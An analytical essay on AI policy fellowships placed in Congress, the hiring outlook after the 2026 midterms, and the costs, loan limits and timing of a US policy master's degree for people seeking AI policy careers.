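In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's chief allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI. Open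 Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics saw a conflict of interest and feared that a network focused on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules on technology companies.

Open Philanthropy announced its first 15 fellows and published profiles of them on its website, which is hard to reconcile with Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was putting its own people where they could write laws about it.

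Stretton's description better fits a different programme, through which the American Association for the Advancement of Science also placed AI fellows in Congress. According to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers in US Congress*, the association said that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money, and that the rest came from foundations, non-profits and individuals.

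Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the institute takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. Horizon also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology.

These replies address the charge that donors direct the fellows. They are less convincing about selection, because a donor can change which views reach a senator by paying for people who already hold them. The Forum series lends this concern some support, since it encouraged readers who shared effective altruism's priorities to seek these placements and recommended the Open Philanthropy fellowship. However, each office chooses its own fellow, and the member decides what legislation to introduce. In an interview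 with Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Zwetsloot said that Horizon looks for humility as well as ambition because fellows work for elected representatives who set the direction.

Both sides have reason to want Congress to employ more experts itself. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, asked in Transformer why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise it could hire directly. One proposal would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until the 1990s, for perhaps $100 million a year. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution.

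### Openings in January 2027

Roll Call's *How to Land a Job Working for a New Member of Congress* (2014) explained that the search for congressional jobs speeds up every two years, when newly elected members hire staff. A change of majority has a larger effect on committees, because the winning party gains jobs to fill and the losing party has to cut staff. The US Policy Careers guide gives the example of early 2021, when Democrats had just taken the Senate and the White House and advertised many positions. The 2026 elections can't repeat all of that, because they won't bring in a new administration that hires people away from the Hill.

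Two weeks before the vote, Irwin wrote that Republicans were expected to lose the House, in which case Democrats would choose most of the committee staff who supply the House's AI expertise. If Democrats won, Democratic applicants would have more openings, while Republican newcomers would compete with experienced committee staff who had just lost their jobs. If control stayed the same, most openings would be in the offices of new members.

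Fellowship applications are due earlier. The deadline for the January 2027 programme in TechCongress' *Upskilling Government with Tech Talent* was 28 June 2026, four months before the midterm elections that decide which party will be hiring.

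## Whether and when to get a policy master's degree

Congress hires many people without graduate degrees, so the case for a policy master's rests mainly on jobs in federal agencies and think tanks.

Policy master's degrees come in two main kinds. A Master of Public Policy or Public Administration usually concentrates on domestic policy and requires courses in economics, statistics and management. A master's in international affairs or security studies covers more history, international relations and military affairs. Universities use these titles so loosely that Chris Blattman, who teaches at the University of Chicago's policy school, has admitted he doesn't know the difference. Applicants learn more from a programme's required courses and the jobs its graduates take than from its title.

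Applicants should also check how practical a programme is. Part 1 of *US Policy Master's Degrees* recommends practitioner programmes for a policy career. These programmes teach students to write policy memos, employ more teachers with government experience, and often leave time for a job. Academic programmes teach theory and research methods, mainly to future researchers. Harvard has both kinds. Its Kennedy School trains practitioners, while its Department of Government concentrates on formal theory and quantitative methods.

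### What the degree offers

The most obvious benefit is the credential, which some employers require and others use to choose between applicants. Students also meet teachers, classmates and alumni who hear about unadvertised jobs. Students learn how agencies and budgets work, pick up Washington's vocabulary, and have time to study a subject such as export controls before a job leaves them too busy. Some internships accept only graduate students, and many students hold a policy job while studying.

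Shaikh (2024), in *Should you pursue an MA degree in International Relations?*, was less positive after finishing a master's at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). Shaikh needed the degree to advance at a Washington think tank, and called the requirement a costly form of gatekeeping that harms the field. The teachers at SAIS included a former acting Treasury Secretary and a former Senate defence staffer, but Shaikh thinks some people overestimate the networking benefits, because policy schools are less selective than the best law, business and medical schools.

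Shaikh considers a full scholarship, a government fellowship or a planned change of career a good reason to get a policy master's degree. Needing the credential is only an "okay" reason, and not knowing what else to do is a bad one.

### Who holds graduate degrees

The value of the credential depends on the employer. At the Office of Management and Budget, a powerful White House office, almost 90 per cent of employees have a graduate degree, and in many agencies more than half do. Older think tanks put more weight on degrees than newer ones. In one comparison the guide cites, 53 per cent of scholars at think tanks founded before 1960 had a PhD, against 13 per cent at those founded after 1980.

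Jobs in Congress are less likely to require a graduate degree. In a survey of Washington-based congressional staff, 39 per cent had only a bachelor's degree and 38 per cent had a graduate degree (23 per cent a master's, 13 per cent a law degree and 2 per cent a PhD). The rest did not report their education, so either group could be larger.

The most detailed figures come from federal personnel records. Most agencies rank jobs on the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15.

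| Grade | Bachelor's degree only | Master's or equivalent | PhD or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 30.2% | 13.3% | 0.5% |
| GS-11 | 34.3% | 19.9% | 1.4% |
| GS-13 | 39.5% | 26.9% | 7.8% |
| GS-15 | 42.5% | 31.7% | 14.2% |

The share of employees with a master's more than doubles between GS-9 and GS-15, but this doesn't show that the degree gets people promoted. Ability may explain both the degree and the rank, as the guide acknowledges about senior officials. Many agency employees take a master's in mid-career, often at the agency's expense, so some may have been promoted before they got the degree. The records include engineers and accountants as well as policy staff, and they don't separate policy degrees from other master's degrees. At every grade in the table, more employees have only a bachelor's degree than have a master's.

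Under federal hiring rules, a bachelor's degree qualifies someone for GS-5 and a master's for GS-9, although relevant experience can often substitute. A master's can therefore help a newcomer start at a higher grade, regardless of its effect on later promotion.

Congressional staff with a master's earn about $15,000 a year more on average than colleagues with only a bachelor's degree. But as with the figures on rank, the degree may not explain the difference, because staff with a master's may also be older or more likely to work for committees.

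### What the degree costs

Tuition at the leading programmes ran from about $31,000 to $66,000 a year when the guide appeared, or $62,000 to $132,000 over two years before financial aid. Lost earnings can be just as large. Someone who leaves a $60,000 job for the usual 21 months gives up $105,000 before tax. The guide also counts living costs, but most of these aren't an extra cost of the degree, because students would have to pay them even if they were working.

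The total cost of Georgetown University's master's in security studies, the guide's first recommendation, can vary widely. Tuition was about $88,300, so a student who gave up that $60,000 job would be about $193,000 worse off. But all the classes are in the evening, and the writers estimate that more than 80 per cent of students work or intern during the degree, often full-time. A student who kept the job would pay only the tuition. One student in the guide negotiated a 25 per cent discount up to 40 per cent, which would reduce the Georgetown tuition to about $53,000.

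If the degree caused the whole $15,000 pay difference, a graduate would need about 13 years to recover $193,000 and less than four to recover $53,000. It would probably take longer, since the degree is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

A few universities charge no tuition. Anschell (2025), in *Policy school can be a really good deal*, reported that Princeton gives every admitted student free tuition, healthcare and $35,000 a year, plus $850 a week for an unpaid summer internship. Yale offers free tuition and up to $27,000 a year. For the person with the $60,000 job, two years at Princeton would cost about $35,000 in lost income.

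Anschell had applied to policy schools but not yet attended one, so the post is better evidence about funding than about the education. Princeton and Yale are free for those admitted, as the post says, but Princeton's main two-year programme takes only about 70 students a year and Yale's about 35. Anschell estimated that Harvard's equivalent attracts three times as many applications as Princeton's and seven times as many as Yale's. The estimate depends on all three having similar acceptance rates, which is doubtful because two of them are free. Applying to both Princeton and Yale is still sensible because neither charges an application fee. Anschell spent about 40 hours on four applications, not counting test preparation.

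Most students have to find money elsewhere. Shaikh had a 55 per cent scholarship and still worked full-time to avoid debt. He quotes Wall Street Journal data on people who graduated in 2015 and 2016 with master's degrees in international relations. Their median debt was 1.97 times income at New York University, 1.29 times at Columbia and 0.82 times at Georgetown.

Part 2 of *US Policy Master's Degrees* describes several other ways to reduce the cost of a degree. The State Department's Rangel and Pickering fellowships pay for a degree in return for five years' service as a diplomat. About 90 per cent of universities pay some of their employees' tuition, so a research job at Georgetown can make a Georgetown degree much cheaper. Defence contractors often contribute $5,000 to $10,000 a year, but usually require the employee to stay with the company. A year at Cambridge studying technology policy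 cost about $43,000 in total, though the writers think British degrees give students fewer useful contacts in Washington.

### Federal loans since July 2026

The guide's advice on borrowing is now out of date. It recommends looking first at federal loans, including Grad PLUS, which let graduate students borrow up to the full cost of a programme. A July 2025 law closed Grad PLUS to most new borrowers, and the Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education Federal Student Loan Program Final Regulations* (2026) put the new limits into effect.

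Since 1 July 2026, graduate students have generally been able to borrow up to $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total in federal loans (Blake 2026, *Trump admin's student loan limits push borrowers to private lenders*). The annual limit already applied to ordinary federal loans, but students could borrow more through Grad PLUS, according to *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Updates*, a University of Illinois Chicago page for its students. A two-year student can now borrow up to $41,000, so the annual limit matters far more than the $100,000 cap.

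| Programme | Tuition per year, 2023–24 | Left to pay after a $20,500 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia, international affairs | $65,550 | $45,050 |
| Johns Hopkins SAIS, international relations | $59,950 | $39,450 |
| Georgetown, security studies | $44,150 | $23,650 |
| George Washington, security policy | $39,900 | $19,400 |
| American University, public administration | $37,500 | $17,000 |

These gaps don't account for financial aid or living costs, and tuition has probably risen since. NAICU, an association of private colleges, says in its summary *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE)* that students who had already enrolled may keep the old limits for a while if they stay enrolled without a break.

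Private lenders can fill the gap for some people, but Krupnick (2026), in *Nowhere to turn*, found many of them wary of students in fields that may not pay well. Krupnick wrote mainly about health care, though a lender could easily have the same doubt about a future Legislative Assistant. Private loans also don't qualify for Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels the rest of a federal loan after the borrower has made ten years of payments while working in government or for a non-profit. The guide already warned against counting on forgiveness, because fewer than 3 per cent of the applications in its figures had succeeded.

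Students in "professional" programmes can borrow $50,000 a year. According to the American Council on Education's *Education Department's Final Rule on Financial Aid* (2026), the final rule counts only 11 fields as professional, including law, medicine and theology but not public policy. On 24 June a federal court suspended part of the definition. NAICU's *Interim Guidance Issued on "Professional" Loans Under RISE Committee* reported that the department was treating 29 fields as professional for the time being and had ruled out 25 programmes.

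It is still safer for policy students to plan on the lower limit unless their school confirms otherwise. A policy master's does not meet two of the criteria in the Department of Education's *Update to List of Professional Degree Programs Due to Court Order* (2026), which are that the study is generally at doctoral level and that the profession generally requires a licence. Schools may also set lower limits of their own, according to *Temporary Changes to Professional Student Loan Limits*, a guide from NASFAA, the association of financial aid officers. The final briefs in the case were due on 4 December, and the court has set no date for a ruling.

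These limits strengthen the case for Shaikh's advice, which follows Blattman's, to choose among the top programmes by funding. The guide tells readers to give a school's other advantages a lot of weight against its price, which was easier to do when the government would lend the whole amount.

### When to go

The guide advises most undergraduates to work for one to three years before enrolling. Working first lets them find out whether they like policy before paying for a degree in it, and the experience helps with admission and financial aid. The average student is about 26 and has two to three years' experience. Shaikh suggests working for two to four years, since people who wait longer may find it hard to go back to student life.

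The guide favours going sooner for five groups: students who already know from internships that they want to work in policy, those with an offer from their first-choice school, those who can't get policy work without the degree, those who can finish a bachelor's and a master's together in five years, and people who have spent years in another field. The last group includes, for example, a software engineer who has led teams and is too senior for an internship but has no policy experience. A master's may well be that engineer's best way in, but this isn't an exception to working first, because the engineer has already worked for years.

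The guide suggests that people looking for policy work consider graduate school if a few dozen applications get no response. That is reasonable if a school offers generous aid, but much riskier if they need a large private loan, because the same employers may be no more interested in hiring them two years later.

Applying to one or two favourite programmes in the last year of college can still make sense. Professors remember the student well enough to write a good reference, and some schools let people defer a place. The danger is that students who get in will enrol because it is the easy choice.

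### Choosing a programme and applying

In part 2, the writers stress choosing a programme that students can combine with a job, an advantage they think applicants undervalue. They also look for relevant courses, few compulsory courses, a good reputation and research centres that hire students. They usually prefer general degrees to specialised ones because a degree in biodefence, for example, is less useful to someone who later moves to AI. International students should ask whether the government classifies a programme as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), since that extends their permission to work after graduation from one year to three.

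The guide recommends Washington schools, all else being equal, and ranks Georgetown first and SAIS second. Among congressional staff with graduate degrees in 2019, four of the five most common universities were in Washington. This is weak evidence that studying there helps, because it counts graduates without comparing success rates, and some Washington programmes produce far more graduates. Georgetown's security programme takes 200 to 300 students a year and the SAIS programme about 345, roughly ten times as many as Yale's. People who already work on the Hill are also likely to choose a course nearby.

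The practical argument for Washington is stronger, because a student can work in an agency or congressional office by day and attend class in the evening. Someone who already has experience and contacts in the city gains less from studying there and might do better at Harvard or Princeton. The guide's reviewers disagreed about how to weigh prestige against location.

Applications for autumn are usually due between December and February. "US Policy Careers" estimates that top programmes accept 15 to 50 per cent of applicants. Students at many of them averaged around 3.6 or 3.7 out of 4 as undergraduates, but experience can make up for lower grades. Applicants should ask for references six to eight weeks ahead and take the GRE, a standardised admissions test, at least a month before the deadline. A high score can help with financial aid even where the test is optional. Applying to several schools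 also helps, since aid varies unpredictably and applicants can use one offer to improve another.

The guide recommends stating a specific career goal in the application essay, even if this means exaggerating one's certainty. The exaggeration is unnecessary, because an applicant can describe a definite current plan without pretending that it will never change.

### Law school, doctorates and STEM degrees

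Law school takes three years. The guide recommends it to people who might want to work as government lawyers, can get into a top school, and want a well-paid alternative to policy. Law students can now borrow far more from the government each year than policy students can.

An American PhD takes five or six years and is usually fully funded. It suits people who want to keep an academic career open or who are aiming for senior science jobs that require one. The guide strongly advises future PhD students against also getting a master's, because the first year or two of the PhD covers much of the same ground. A student could enter a funded PhD and leave after two years with a free master's, but the guide warns that applying with this plan may be unethical and that the courses mostly teach research methods.

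STEM degrees give people technical knowledge that policy offices need, but the guide advises against getting one just to enter policy, because it takes a lot of work and teaches little about government. People who already have a STEM degree can try the fellowships designed for them before paying for another qualification.

### Urgency about AI

The guide accepts that urgency is a reason against any graduate degree, especially a six-year PhD on an unrelated subject. But it says, without explaining why, that urgency is rarely a decisive reason for someone who wants to work on AI policy to skip a master's.

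The timing looks worse now than it did in 2023. AI has advanced quickly, and the three to five years that 80,000 Hours gave for the most important decisions will end by late 2030. Someone who applies this winter would start in autumn 2027 and graduate in mid-2029. An undergraduate who finishes in 2027, works for two years and then enrols would graduate in 2031.

Whether that delay matters depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. A congressional staffer who already handles AI would give up two years of direct work by leaving for a full-time programme, and urgency should usually decide against it. The same staffer could keep the job while taking an evening degree at Georgetown. An engineer rejected by every fellowship may get into policy sooner through a master's, since internships can begin in the first year. The guide's claim still holds for the evening student and the engineer,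 but it is too strong for full-time study that interrupts useful work.

The free programmes at Princeton and Yale have a drawback for people in a hurry, because both are hours from Washington. One dean told Anschell that some students work full-time and that working 20 hours a week is fairly common, but few congressional offices would let a policy aide work remotely for two years. Anschell lists short AI timelines as a reason against policy school, but also describes the degree as a two-year investment in a 40-year career. That investment looks much better if the important decisions take longer than expected.

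### Fewer federal jobs to aim for

The guide repeatedly names the Presidential Management Fellowship, a two-year federal programme for people with advanced degrees, as a goal for graduates. Shaikh also put it first among the government fellowships he considered a good reason to enrol. In February 2025, President Trump ordered an end to the programme. His administration has since made large cuts to the federal workforce and dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency.

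These changes weaken the case for the degree for agency jobs, where it used to be strongest. There are now fewer of these jobs, and new graduates compete for them against experienced officials who have lost theirs. The degree could still help a candidate stand out, since employers with many applicants may rely even more on credentials, but that is a weak reason to take out a large private loan.

80,000 Hours' edition of *US Policy Master's Degrees* reflected none of this as of September 2026. It still recommended Grad PLUS loans, listed tuition for 2023–24 and repeated the claim about urgency. Its example of a specific career goal for an application essay was becoming a Presidential Management Fellow at USAID.
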